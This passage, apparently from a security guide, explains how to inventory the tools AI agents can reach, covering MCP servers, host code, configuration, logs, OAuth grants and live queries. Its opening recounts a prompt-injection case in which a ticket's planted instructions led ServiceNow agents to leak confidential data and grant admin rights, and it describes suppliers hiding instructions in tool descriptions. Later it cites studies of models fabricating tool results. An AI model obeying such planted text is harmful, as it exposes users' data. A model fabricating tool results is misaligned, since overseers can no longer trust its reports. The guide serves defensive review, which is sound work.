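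That user filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to work on the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the system and to make a malicious user an administrator.

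Someone who reviewed only the categorizing agent would have found little to worry about. The danger came from default settings that put agents published to the same channel on the same team and let them find each other. The attack also required the second agent's tools to run without supervision.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended, and it clarified its documentation. The tools were therefore known and, at least after the report, reviewed and permitted. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has an interest in calling the settings unsafe. ServiceNow can also reply that customers can change them. But AppOmni says that administrators often don't realize their agents are on the same team. It's hard to defend a default that lets anyone who can file a ticket influence an agent that edits records.

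To find this route, reviewers need an inventory that records whether each tool returns text that outsiders can write, and which other tools the same session can reach, including through other agents. They can then look for dangerous combinations of tools.

### A supplier who controls a tool or its definition

A supplier may write a tool's code, its definition or both. If a customer's host connects to a malicious supplier's tool and the model calls it, the supplier receives every argument the model sends and can choose what the tool returns. The supplier can also put instructions in the tool's description, which the model may read even if it never calls the tool. If the tool server runs on the user's machine, its code can usually do whatever that user can.

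Suppose a product uses another company's tool to look up shipping rates, and the tool's description contains an instruction to send the customer's full message "for accuracy". The supplier collects the messages, and nobody complains because the rates are correct. A reviewer would find no fault in the product's own code.

An honest supplier can create the same risk if someone takes over its server or buys a domain name it has let expire, or if the supplier adds a dangerous tool by mistake. The agent that Costello used for BodySnatcher came with ServiceNow's software, so a customer who had listed only the agents its own staff had built would have missed it.

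Approving a connection may also mean approving tools that don't exist yet. Asana's documentation says that every authorization covers all of its MCP tools, including "any tools added in the future". A security team that approved the connection because the tools only read data might later find that the assistant can also change data, within the limits of the user's own permissions. To catch this, the inventory should name the supplier of each tool's code and definition, and keep a copy of the definition that the reviewer approved.

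None of the incidents at ServiceNow, Asana and Binance involved a malicious supplier of an AI tool, so they provide little evidence of how common such suppliers are. But the Binance thieves did use tampered software. Besides the interview assignment, they tricked an employee in June into downloading a fake version of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. Developers often install tool servers from the internet in much the same way, and OX Security's test showed that most marketplaces would accept a malicious one.

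### What a list of tools gives an attacker

A list of tools is useful to all four attackers. An outsider learns from it which calls a server accepts and how to format them. A user may find the names of tools meant for someone else. A third party often can't see the assistant's replies, so knowing the right tool in advance saves a lot of guessing. A supplier can learn which of the customer's other tools are worth targeting through its own tool's description. Developers write tool definitions in clear, detailed language to help the model, so the definitions are just as clear to an attacker.

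BodySnatcher shows how useful such information can be to an attacker. The attack needed the identifiers of a powerful agent and of the administrator role. Both were the same at every ServiceNow customer, so an attacker could look them up in one installation and use them to attack another.

Some companies publish their lists anyway. Asana's *MCP Tools Reference* describes each tool and gives example questions that would lead a model to use it. Customers need this information to decide whether to connect the server, and an attacker could probably get it by opening an account.

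The usual argument for publishing is that secrecy is no substitute for checking each call. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Tool names are also hard to keep secret. A user can ask the model what tools it has, many tool servers are open source, and anyone could guess a name like `issue_refund`.

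Secrecy can also hurt defenders. ServiceNow blocked customers from opening the workflow that started agents in its design program, and it hid the source code of the script that contained the workflow's identifier. Costello still got the identifier with a one-line command available to any administrator, but the restrictions made it harder for ordinary customers to discover that their undeployed agents could run.

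The argument for publishing the tool list is strongest when the attacker is an outsider or a dishonest user. If the server correctly checks every call, knowing a tool's name doesn't help them run it. The argument is weaker when the attacker is a third party, whose calls can pass the check because they come from an authorized person's session. Hiding the list might make this attacker's work harder, but probably not by much. The ticket in Costello's Now Assist test told the first agent to look for others that could do the job. ServiceNow's software found the agent that could edit records, even though the ticket didn't name it.

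Showing each caller only the tools they may use still makes sense, since a shorter list also gives the model fewer chances to pick the wrong one. But a team shouldn't record a tool as protected just because it is hidden. The inventory is more sensitive than the list of tools, because it also shows which tools nobody has reviewed and which credentials they use. A company can publish its tool definitions and still restrict the inventory to the people who maintain and review the tools.

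## Building the first list from code, configuration and admin records

A team can build a first inventory without running the assistant, because most of the information needed is already in source code, configuration files, admin consoles and logs. None of these sources covers every tool. Before searching them, the team should agree on what counts as one tool and what to record about each. Otherwise, people searching different sources will produce lists that are hard to combine.

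### What to count and what to record

Servers are easier to count than tools, but a list of servers leaves out most of what a reviewer needs. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) reports that Uber has more than 800 MCP servers and 5,000 tools, or about six tools per server. A list of the 800 servers wouldn't show which of them can delete a record, and approving a server would mean approving all its tools. The list would also omit the tools in a host's own code, which Anthropic says account for most tool traffic.

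Each tool therefore needs its own entry. The invented customer-support product could record its refund tool like this:

| Field | Invented entry for the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Stable identity | Support assistant, `issue_refund` |
| Owner | A named engineer on the assistant team; the payments team owns the endpoint |
| Where it runs | The host's server code |
| Whose credentials it uses | A service account that all staff sessions share |
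| Data read | Order number and amount paid |
| Actions taken | Pays a refund on any order, up to the amount paid |
| Contexts in which it should appear | Supervisors, on the case-closing screen |
| Discovery source | Search of the host's code, 1 December 2026 |
| Review status | Not reviewed; copy of the definition saved |

The owner should be someone who can answer questions about the tool and switch it off. Under "Data read", the team should also note whether outsiders can write any of the text the tool returns. If a tool combines several operations behind an "action" parameter, the entry should list every operation.

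The context field records only what the company intends. The separate field for where the tool actually runs stays empty until someone has tested it. Any other field that nobody could fill in should be marked "unknown", since a reader might take a blank credentials field to mean that the tool needs no credentials.

### Removing duplicates

A tool's name isn't enough to identify it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, connected the code editor Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool named `send_email`. Cursor ran whichever tool came first in its list, regardless of which one the model chose. An inventory that merged tools with the same name would hide this problem, and a reviewer might check only a harmless one and approve both.

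The application's name plus the tool's name is usually enough to identify a tool in a host's own code. For a tool on a server, the identity has to include the server. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) identifies a remote server by its URL, and a local server by the command that starts it plus the package or file path that the command runs. If 50 employees have connected the same URL, the inventory has one server with 50 users, even if they gave their connections different names.

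Trent's rule needs an exception for relays such as the `mcp-remote` package, which pass messages between the host and a remote server. For example, the developer cyanheads publishes a server that users can connect to either by entering its URL or by having their computer run `bunx mcp-remote` followed by the same URL. Applied literally, the rule would count the second setup as a separate, local server. It could also merge unrelated remote servers, because everyone who uses the relay has the same command and package in their settings. For relays, the team should identify the server by the URL that follows the command.

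Two computers with the same local server may have different tools. Li and Gao point out that employees often start a server with the command `npx` and the tag `latest`, which fetches the newest version from a public package registry. An employee who restarted the server this morning could have a tool that a colleague doesn't have yet. The inventory can keep one entry for the server, but it should record the version on each machine.

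MCP also lets a server vary its tool list according to the caller's credentials, so one URL can offer different tools to different people. When the team copies a tool list from a log or a screen, it should note whose account produced the list.

### Where to look

Each of these sources covers tools that the others tend to miss:

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, including page code | Tools that the company's own developers wrote, even if nobody has used them | Tools on other companies' servers; names that the program creates as it runs |
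| Configuration files | Servers that a host or an employee has connected | The individual tools on those servers |
| Admin consoles and connector catalogues | Connections that administrators have made available | Connections that employees made elsewhere |
| Endpoint-security data | AI agents and their server settings on managed computers | Unmanaged computers and unsupported agents |
| Network and gateway logs | Remote servers in use and, with the right settings, the names of tools | Local servers, undecrypted traffic and servers that nobody used during the logging period |
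| OAuth grants | Applications that can act for a user, and their scopes | Individual tools; servers that use a fixed key or no login |

A company reviewing its own product should start with the code. A company that mainly wants to know what its employees have connected to coding assistants will learn more from the employees' configuration files and computers.

### Searching source code

Static detection finds tools by analyzing code without running it. A scanner can convert each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and look for the calls that developers use to register tools. Unlike a text search for `issue_refund`, this doesn't require already knowing the tool's name.

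Li and Gao's program MCPInspect finds tool definitions in the source code of MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It looks for functions marked with `@mcp.tool()` in Python and calls to `addTool` in the other two languages. It also recognizes servers whose developers wrote the response to `tools/list` by hand. If a tool's definition and function are in different files, MCPInspect follows the imports between them. It records each tool's parameters, description, and start and end line numbers in the code, which is enough to begin an inventory entry.

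An ordinary host may not use any of these calls, because its developers can build the list of definitions however they like. In that case, the team can start from the code that sends requests to the model's provider. Every definition the model receives must pass through that code, so tracing the list back from there leads to each place that adds to it. This search also finds tools that the provider runs, such as web search, which a developer can turn on in the request without writing a function.

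To find callable tools that the model is never shown, the team also has to read the code that receives the model's requests and runs the functions. In the invented product, that code will run any function by name, so the inventory should include every function the code can reach, even those the developers never meant to be tools.

The team should search page code separately, looking for WebMCP registration calls in its front-end code and in any outside scripts that its pages load. Scanners are less helpful here. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that recognizes 12 ways of marking a function as a tool in Python but only searches JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that doesn't support JavaScript. MCPInspect supports JavaScript, but it looks for the calls that MCP servers use, and a page that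 registers a tool with the browser may not contain any of them.

### What static detection misses

Static detection works best when a developer has written each tool's name and description directly in the code. The following invented example creates tools from an API specification instead:

```python
for operation in load_spec("orders-api.yaml"):
    server.add_tool(make_tool(operation))
```

The one registration call in this code might create three tools or three hundred. Their names are in the specification, which may be in another repository or be fetched over the network when the program starts. If someone adds a "delete order" operation to the specification, the assistant gets a new tool without any change to these two lines. Li and Gao say MCPInspect can't correctly extract tools that a program registers by looping over a list.

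A host may load every plugin in a folder, or every plugin an administrator has turned on, so its code shows how tools are loaded but not which ones. Developers can also write their own wrapper around a framework's registration call, and a scanner that looks only for the standard call may miss tools registered through the wrapper. For a tool that another company hosts, the repository may contain only a URL.

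A scanner's report should list these places as unresolved. A person can then read the specification or the plugin folder, or the team can query the running system for its list of tools. If the scanner skips these places without reporting them, the team's list will look complete but will probably be missing the tools that change most often.

Accuracy figures for scanners can give false reassurance about a tool list. Li and Gao manually checked 41 randomly selected servers from the 377 in one registry that MCPInspect had marked as vulnerable. Four were false alarms, so the precision, or share of reported findings that are correct, was about 90%. This figure doesn't show recall, the share of real cases that a program finds. MCPInspect could have the same precision whether it had overlooked ten vulnerable servers or a thousand. The check also tested vulnerability findings, so it doesn't measure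 how often MCPInspect mistakes an ordinary function for a tool.

Li and Gao also report 31,058 successful extractions from four registries that listed 52,539 servers. They describe these as extracted tools but use the same figures as server counts when they calculate vulnerability rates. Either way, the gap between the two totals doesn't measure how many tools MCPInspect missed, because some of the listed servers were duplicates, had disappeared or offered no tools, while others contained code that MCPInspect couldn't parse.

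Other studies measure recall, though again for vulnerabilities. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established code analyzers found only 14–25% of the known problems in a benchmark of agent software. Agent Audit found 40 of 42 problems in a different benchmark, where the general-purpose analyzer Semgrep found 10. Zhang and colleagues built both Agent Audit and that benchmark, so the tool may do less well on code they didn't choose. The results suggest a company shouldn't rely on its existing code scanner to analyze agents.

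AgentFlow's developers looked for missed cases more directly by inspecting 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't reported as risky. They found 9 risks it should have caught. It missed some of them because the program used custom wrappers or attached tools as it ran, and either practice could also hide a tool from an inventory.

### Configuration files and employees' computers

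A host's configuration usually lists the servers it connects to. For a company's own product, the configuration may be a file in the repository, a setting in the deployment system or a row in a database. On an employee's computer, each AI program tends to have its own file, such as `mcp.json` for Cursor. Agent Audit can read nine such formats. Each entry gives a URL for a remote server, or a command and its arguments for a local one. The team can use these details to remove duplicates.

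Configuration files often contain secrets. Li and Gao checked 5,659 sample configurations that server developers had posted on a public registry and found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked. Employees' private files probably contain many more. A script that collects these files should record the name of a variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` but not its value, so that anyone who steals the inventory doesn't also get the secrets.

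Many companies already run endpoint-security software, which monitors employees' computers for attacks, and some of these products now look for AI agents. Microsoft Defender can list the agents on a computer and the MCP servers in their settings. This saves the team from writing its own script for every program, but it only covers the agents and devices that Defender supports. Its requirements include a particular license and Microsoft's own antivirus in active mode. Microsoft announced the feature for Windows and macOS, but its documentation mentions only Windows, so a team with Macs should test it on one before relying on the results.

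Microsoft Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If an employee runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer, Defender shows one agent. Those folders could have different servers connected, so the team should check whether the entry includes every server.

### Admin consoles and the case of 122 against 5

Administrators can often see in a console which connections their company has made available to an assistant. In August 2026, a reader told Trent that the Copilot Connectors page in one Microsoft tenant (a company's own area within Microsoft's cloud services) showed 122 MCP connections. But Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI and the Applications page in Defender each showed 5 MCP servers.

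Trent explains that both numbers could be right because they count different things. The Connectors page lists what Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, may connect to. It includes connectors that Microsoft publishes and turns on by default, so the number can be large even if hardly anyone uses them. The other two pages list servers that Defender has discovered and classified. Both showed 5, but both rely on what Defender can detect, so their agreement doesn't make the figure more reliable.

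Neither number is a full count of the servers the company's agents can reach, because an employee may have connected a coding assistant to a local server that appears in neither list. Trent recommends starting with four groups: the connectors that administrators control, the online services that Defender or a catalogue already lists, the servers in the settings of employees' AI programs, and the unapproved servers that appear only in network traffic or a scan. The first inventory includes everything that appears in at least one of these groups.

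If each of the 122 connections leads to a single server, the two lists together contain at most 127 servers, or fewer if some servers appear in both lists or several connections lead to the same server. A team that kept only the servers that appeared in both lists would have at most five. It would probably discard most of the unapproved servers it was looking for, because they are unlikely to be in a catalogue of approved ones.

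The numbers come from one reader's description of one tenant, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. But the explanation follows from what the pages are designed to show, and any company with several consoles could have the same problem. Before comparing two totals, a team should check what each console counts and what causes a server to appear in it.

A connection that nobody uses still belongs in the inventory if an agent could use it. The team can give it a lower priority for review or ask an administrator to turn it off. Trent also suggests recording which groups of employees have each connector and whether it can add new tools automatically.

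### Network and gateway logs

Network logs can reveal remote servers that no administrator has approved, but MCP traffic is hard to recognize because a server can use any web address. *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* (Gerstenhaber and Johnson) reports that Cloudflare first searched its logs for addresses containing "mcp", which missed servers at ordinary addresses and occasionally flagged unrelated services.

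Cloudflare now looks for `MCP-Protocol-Version`, a header that newer clients include in their requests. The July 2026 version of MCP also puts the method and tool name in headers. Logging those headers can record a call to `get_weather` without storing the rest of the message. Older or nonstandard clients may not send any of these headers, so a request without them could still be MCP.

The company has to decrypt the traffic before it can read the headers. Even then, the logs won't include local servers or a laptop that connects to the internet outside the company's network. Gerstenhaber and Johnson were announcing a Cloudflare product, but they state these limits plainly.

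Some logs also include the content of messages. The preview version of Microsoft's network logging records MCP requests and responses, up to 65 KB per event. One logged response to `tools/list` can give the team the full list of tools for that user, including tools that nobody has called, though a very long list might exceed the limit. Microsoft advises identifying servers by URL, because self-reported client and server names can be missing from the log. Only people who need these logs should have access to them, since the content may include customers' data.

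Companies that put their own tool servers behind an API gateway should check whether it can report on individual tools. Google Cloud's *Monitor and analyze MCP traffic with Hub API insights* describes a filter that shows traffic for a single tool, such as `create_refund`, instead of only the total for the `/mcp` address. A log of calls will still leave out a tool that runs once a year, as well as tools in a host's own code, such as the invented product's `issue_refund`.

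### OAuth grants

When someone authorizes an application through OAuth, the service usually keeps a record of the grant. An administrator can often export these records for the whole company. They show which applications have access to mail, files or code, who authorized them and which scopes they have. The records can reveal an AI service that an employee connected from a personal computer, which the company's endpoint software and network logs would miss.

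Grants are most useful for filling in the credentials field and finding the upper limit on what a server's tools can do, but reviewers can learn little from them about the tools themselves. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that users of GitHub's MCP server give its tools blanket access to their repositories. That grant would look the same whether the server had one tool for reading files or fifty for changing them.

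The NSA also notes that authorization in MCP is optional. Servers that have no login or use a fixed key won't appear among the grants. About half of the open-source servers in Skverer's study used a fixed key. A grant may also remain long after the employee has stopped using the application. It still belongs on the list, because whoever holds the token may be able to use it.

### Combining the results

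Suppose a search of the example product's code finds 22 named tools and a loop that generates more from an API specification. The host's configuration includes a remote server for shipping rates, and a network log contains that server's list of 6 tools. The OAuth records show that an employee has authorized an unfamiliar mail assistant, but not what tools it has. The first inventory would contain 28 named tools and two unresolved entries, one for the loop and one for the mail assistant.

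The unresolved entries need owners too, or they are likely to stay unresolved. If two sources conflict, the team should keep both versions until someone has checked. For example, a tool might be listed as read-only in a design document but have an OAuth grant that allows changes. The team should also record every source where it found each tool, because the overlap between sources can help it estimate how many tools it missed.

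### Scanners and bills of materials

Many open-source scanners look for dangerous tools rather than list every tool, so they are useful once a team knows which tools to check. *MalTool* (2026) tests three of these scanners, from Cisco, Tencent and Ant Group, which use a language model to search a tool's code and description for signs of malicious behavior.

Other programs produce a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three other such programs on the same 100 Python projects. They counted "capabilities", which include tools, MCP servers and packaged skills.

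| Program | What it mainly records | Links agents to their tools | Capabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | Agents, models, prompts and capabilities | Yes | 565 |
| Drako | Agents, models, prompts and capabilities | No | 194 |
| Cisco AI BOM | Models | No | 4 |
| Trusera AI-BOM | Models and software packages | No | 0 |

Wang and colleagues both developed AgentFlow and chose the categories, and a higher count could include mistakes. The counts also don't show how many capabilities the projects had. But Trusera's program produced 3,615 entries, none of which were tools, so a long AI bill of materials may not help at all with a tool inventory. A team can test a program on a small project whose tools it already knows before running it on everything else.

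When a project has several agents, the team may know without these links that the project contains an email tool, but not whether the agent that reads customers' messages can use it. In a separate test on 60 projects, AgentFlow found 314 capabilities, compared with 54 for Agentic Radar and 35 for Agent-Wiz. Agentic Radar failed to analyze 29 of the projects, which probably explains part of its low total.

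The scanner agent-bom starts from configuration. According to its documentation, it finds the settings of AI programs, lists their agents, servers and packages, and can show every location it searched. A team can use those locations to notice that the scanner never looked at a program its employees use. Agent-bom has to connect to the running servers to classify what the tools can do.

It can export its results in SPDX or CycloneDX, two of the main formats for software bills of materials. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) concludes that the existing standards don't capture the full complexity of AI systems. For tools, the problem is that a reviewer can't tell from a package's name and version what the model can use it to do.

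*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an extension called the "Agent Bill of Materials", which covers everything that influences an agent, including its model, prompts and servers. Its sample entry for an MCP server includes a version, a signature and a hash (a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does). These details would help a team confirm that it is running the software it approved.

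*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes a "Semantic MCP-BOM" that is closer to a tool inventory. It records each tool's name, description and parameter schema, along with high-risk parameters and any approval steps. A supplier could provide most of this with its server. The customer would still need to record its own information, such as which employees should have the tool and whether its security team has reviewed it.

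## Listing tools by querying the running system

Searching the code of the hypothetical customer-support product didn't reveal the names of the tools that a loop generates from an API specification. A team can find such tools by recording the requests that the host sends to the model, querying each tool server, or asking the assistant which tools it has. Recorded requests are the most reliable evidence of what the model receives, and the assistant's answer is the least reliable.

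### Recording the request to the model

The best place to copy the tool definitions is the last step before the request leaves the host, after all the code that adds or removes tools has run. A log written earlier may miss tools that a plugin or framework adds afterward. If the team can't change the host's code, it can often send the requests through a proxy, which records each one and forwards it to the model's provider.

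Companies that already monitor their software may find tool definitions in their traces, which are step-by-step records of what a program did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for tracing, includes a field for these definitions but makes it opt-in. A trace may lack them because the developers didn't turn the field on.

The team should store the tool definitions with the user's role, screen and workflow stage, and discard the rest of the request, which contains customers' messages and sometimes credentials. For example, OpenAI doesn't store the access token for a remote tool server, so the host has to send it with every request.

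Suppose the team records a request from a supervisor's session on the invented product's case-closing screen and finds 25 tool definitions. Twelve are for tools among the 22 that the code search found by name, 6 come from the shipping-rates server, and 7 new ones, such as `delete_order`, come from the loop. The other 10 named tools may appear on other screens or for other roles, where the loop may also produce more tools.

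### Tools that the provider adds

Some entries in a request stand for definitions that the provider holds or fetches itself. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists tools such as web search and code execution that a developer turns on by naming a type, while Anthropic keeps the schema on its side. A developer can also give Anthropic the URL of a tool server and let it fetch the definitions. The list of tools in such a request could look like this:

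```json
"tools": [
  { "type": "web_search_20260209", "name": "web_search" },
  { "type": "mcp_toolset", "mcp_server_name": "calendar" },
  { "name": "issue_refund", "description": "...", "input_schema": { "type": "object" } }
]
```

A script that counted these entries would report three tools, but the second entry could stand for dozens. Anthropic's *MCP connector* turns on every tool that a server offers unless the developer restricts them. To get their names, the team also has to record the response. With a beta option from September 2026, the response starts with an `mcp_tool_listing` block that contains the server's tool definitions. OpenAI returns a similar `mcp_list_tools` item. Both services normally reuse the list for the rest of the conversation, so the team needs the first response.

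OpenAI's item lists only imported tools, so it leaves out any the developer excluded. Anthropic's block lists the tools the server returned, which may include some the developer turned off.

Comparing the block with the developer's settings can also reveal a broken restriction. Suppose a developer turns off `delete_all_events`, and the server's owner later renames that tool `clear_calendar`. The old setting no longer matches anything, and the renamed tool is on by default. The developer gets no error, because Anthropic only logs a warning on its own side when the settings name a tool that doesn't exist.

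A recorded request also leaves out any server that failed to load that day. If a mistake in a settings file caused the failure, the assistant will gain that server's tools once someone corrects it. Claude Code, a coding assistant from Anthropic, can report skipped servers when it starts, and the team should save that report with the request.

If the company bought its assistant as a finished product, the team may not be able to record requests. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* explains that traffic to the remote connectors in Claude's apps starts in Anthropic's cloud, even when someone uses the desktop app, so a proxy on the company's network can't record it.

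### Deferred loading

Long tool lists are expensive and make it harder for a model to pick the right tool. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the definitions from five common servers can take up about 55,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, before the model does any work. Many hosts therefore use deferred loading. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others, and loads more definitions when it needs them. One recorded request can then understate the tool surface, by an amount that depends on who runs the search:

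| Who runs the search | What a recorded request contains | Where to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every ordinary tool's full definition, loaded or not | Tool servers that Anthropic connects to |
| OpenAI | The functions that the host declared, and the details of each deferred tool server | Search results in the response, and the servers |
| The host's own code | The search tool and whatever the model has loaded so far | The host's registry of tools |
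| A gateway or supplier | Two or three general-purpose tools | The server behind the gateway, or the supplier's catalogue |

With Anthropic's search, the host still sends every definition, because Anthropic needs them to run the search. A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools, and each search returns five by default. The request is therefore a convenient source for an inventory, because it contains far more definitions than the model has received.

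OpenAI's *Tool search* also lets the host run the search and return tools that weren't in the original request. A host can also add tools partway through a conversation with an `additional_tools` item. A script that reads only the request's main list of tools would miss tools added either way. In a forum post, *Responses API 500 when tool_search is used again*, a developer says they use host-run search because "different users/accounts/phases expose different tool sets". A single recording is most likely to miss tools that vary in this way.

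A host can build the same thing without the provider's help. Model Context Protocol advises host developers to fetch every definition as usual but give the model only a tool called `search_tools`. It suggests doing this once the definitions fill 1–5% of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Connecting one more server could push a host over that threshold, and the next recorded request would then contain fewer definitions even though the assistant has gained tools. A host can also wait to connect to a server until the model needs it, so the team should read the host's list of available servers too.

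Developers may get deferred loading without choosing it. OpenAI's Agents API defers MCP tools automatically if the model and provider support it. According to Anthropic's March 2026 documentation, tool search is on by default in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Anthropic adds that the SDK may drop loaded definitions when it compacts a long conversation, so a request late in a conversation can contain fewer tools than an earlier one.

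Sometimes even a tool server's own list is incomplete. MuleSoft's *MCP Tools Progressive Disclosure Policy* describes a gateway setting that hides a server's tools behind `search_tools` and `invoke_tool`. In *MCP Tool Bloat*, Lebedel writes that the integration company StackOne offers more than 61,000 actions through two tools, one that searches and one that executes. Lebedel works for StackOne, but the company has little reason to exaggerate this problem for reviewers. An inventory that listed only those two tools would be accurate but wouldn't show reviewers which actions are available. The team should mark such a tool as unresolved until it has the catalogue of actions that its own company's accounts can run.

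### Querying each tool server

Querying a server directly can show tools that a host filters out or defers. With MCP, the team can first send `server/discover`, which every server on the July 2026 version must support. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) explains that the reply gives the server's protocol versions and capabilities, such as tools or resources, but doesn't name any tools. The server also reports its own name, which the protocol doesn't verify.

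The team then sends `tools/list`. Here is an invented exchange with the shipping-rates server, shortened by leaving out the definitions and the version details that each request must carry:

```text
Request:  {"id": 1, "method": "server/discover"}
Reply:    {"id": 1, "result": {"supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
           "capabilities": {"tools": {}, "resources": {}}}}

Request:  {"id": 2, "method": "tools/list"}
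Reply:    {"id": 2, "result": {"tools": [6 definitions],
           "nextCursor": "p2"}}

Request:  {"id": 3, "method": "tools/list", "params": {"cursor": "p2"}}
Reply:    {"id": 3, "result": {"tools": [3 definitions]}}
```

The network log and the recorded request each contained six shipping tools, but the server has nine. The host apparently reads only the first page of the server's tool list. If an update to the host's MCP library fixes this bug, the model will receive three more tools, one of which might cancel shipments.

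The server decides how many tools to put on a page. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) tells clients to repeat the request with each new cursor until a reply has no `nextCursor`. An empty string is a valid cursor and doesn't mark the end, but Python and JavaScript treat it as false, so a Python loop that begins `while cursor:` would stop too early.

Older servers don't recognize `server/discover`, but Model Context Protocol's design document for the change describes how a client can fall back to `initialize`. Over HTTP, an older server rejects the new style of request with the status code 400, and the client then opens a session with `initialize` before asking for the tools. With a local server, the client should try `server/discover` first and switch to `initialize` if the server reports an unknown method or an unsupported version. The team may also want to query older servers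 more than once, because versions before July 2026 let servers vary their tools from one connection to the next, according to the protocol's list of changes.

Asking a remote server for its list of tools doesn't run any of them. But querying a local server usually means starting it, which runs its code. If the team doesn't know where a local server came from, it should query the server on an isolated machine with no real credentials.

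### Resources and prompts

MCP servers can also offer resources and prompts, which don't appear in the reply to `tools/list`. Model Context Protocol (2026) defines resources as sources of data, such as files or database records, and prompts as reusable templates for working with a model. To list these, the team also has to send `resources/list`, `resources/templates/list` and `prompts/list`, and follow the cursors in the same way.

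A server can use resources to give a host access to customer records without offering a tool that reads them. A resource template is an address with a blank for a value such as an order number, so one template can cover every order in the database. Model Context Protocol says that tools can return links to resources that aren't in the resource list, so even the full list may leave out some data.

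Prompts are another place to hide instructions, because the server's author wrote them and a model may read them. The reply to `server/discover` can also include general instructions for the model. The team should save a copy of the prompts and these instructions.

How much of this reaches a model depends on the host. For example, Anthropic's connector supports only tool calls, so a company that uses only that connector can give resources and prompts a lower priority. But the same server may offer them to another host.

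### Asking the assistant

The quickest method is to ask the assistant, "What tools do you have available?" Anthropic uses this question in its code examples. Asking requires no special access, so it may be the only way to get a tool list from a running product that the company bought.

An assistant asked to list its tools may omit one because the developers told it not to discuss its tools, or because it hasn't loaded the definition yet. It may merge tools, saying "I can help with orders" when it has separate tools for looking up, canceling and refunding an order. It may invent a tool, perhaps because other assistants commonly have one or because somebody mentioned it earlier in the conversation. Even an answer without these errors would leave out callable tools that the host never listed for the model.

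No published study appears to have measured how complete these answers are. The closest research looks at what models claim about using tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer involved fabricated tool use, in which the model gave a result without having successfully called a tool.

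The test software was part of the cause. Some models wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool. One model called tools in 61% of its runs with this software, and in 93.5% when the researchers used the model's native format for tool calls. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much weaker than today's best models.

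*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that told them how to report a failure cut the rate to about a tenth.

Neither result is an error rate for tool lists. Copying names from a list of definitions is probably easier than reporting that a tool has failed, and a current model may do it almost perfectly when the definitions are in its input. But the studies show that an assistant's description of its own tool use can depend heavily on the prompt and the surrounding software.

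A team that uses this method should start a new conversation and ask for exact names and parameters, one tool per line. If the assistant has a search tool, the team can ask it to search for words such as "refund", "delete" and "export". The team should check the code or a server for any name that appears in no other source. The assistant's answer may be incomplete, so the team should never remove a tool from the inventory because the assistant didn't mention it.

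### Finding forgotten servers from outside

All of these methods start from an assistant or server that somebody knows about. A company may also have tool servers that nobody remembers, such as one left over from a demonstration. The company can look for those on the public internet, as an attacker would.

There is no standard directory to check. A proposal submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, would have each domain announce its MCP server at a fixed web path or in a DNS record. Even if companies adopt it, they are unlikely to announce a server they have forgotten. For now, the team has to collect candidates from other sources:

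- **Certificate logs** are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Searching them for the company's domain can reveal a name such as `mcp-demo.example.com`. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` hides individual names, and the logs never show the path after the name.
- **Package registries and code repositories** may contain a server that an employee published, sometimes with the address of a live copy in its documentation. The security company Rapid7 found servers by searching repositories for code that imports MCP's software kits. It then removed those that wouldn't run and read the tool schemas of the rest.
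- **Scan databases**, such as the one Censys runs, record what answered at public internet addresses. The team can search them for the company's address ranges and domain names.

The team can then send `server/discover` to each candidate, trying common paths such as `/mcp`. The reply helps the team decide what to do next:

| Reply | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and capabilities | A current MCP server | List its tools, resources and prompts |
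| An error that lists supported versions | An MCP server on another version | Retry with a listed version |
| Another error with status 400, or "method not found" | Possibly an older MCP server | Try `initialize` |
| A request to log in | Unclear | Keep the candidate and look for its owner |
| An ordinary web page or "page not found" | Probably no MCP server at this path | Try other common paths |

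A company looking for its own servers should include those that require a login, which Padilla's *Exposed by Design* left out. A password-protected server can still be forgotten, and a former employee may know the password. The team should send these requests only to machines the company owns or has permission to test, and should list the tools without calling them.

A search from outside can miss servers on employees' computers and private networks, as well as servers that outside assistants use every day. OpenAI offers a tunnel that connects its models to a private server without putting the server on the public internet. Claude's remote connectors need a server that Anthropic can reach over the internet, but according to the Anthropic page, the server only has to accept connections from Anthropic's own addresses. A firewall that blocks all other addresses would hide the server from a scanner.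 A server on a cloud platform may also use the platform's domain name, in which case a search for the company's domain won't find it.

### Common faults in live queries

A query can return a plausible list and still be wrong. Each of the most common faults leaves a sign that the team can check for:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Reading only the first page | The last reply still contains a `nextCursor`, or the list stops at a round number such as 50 |
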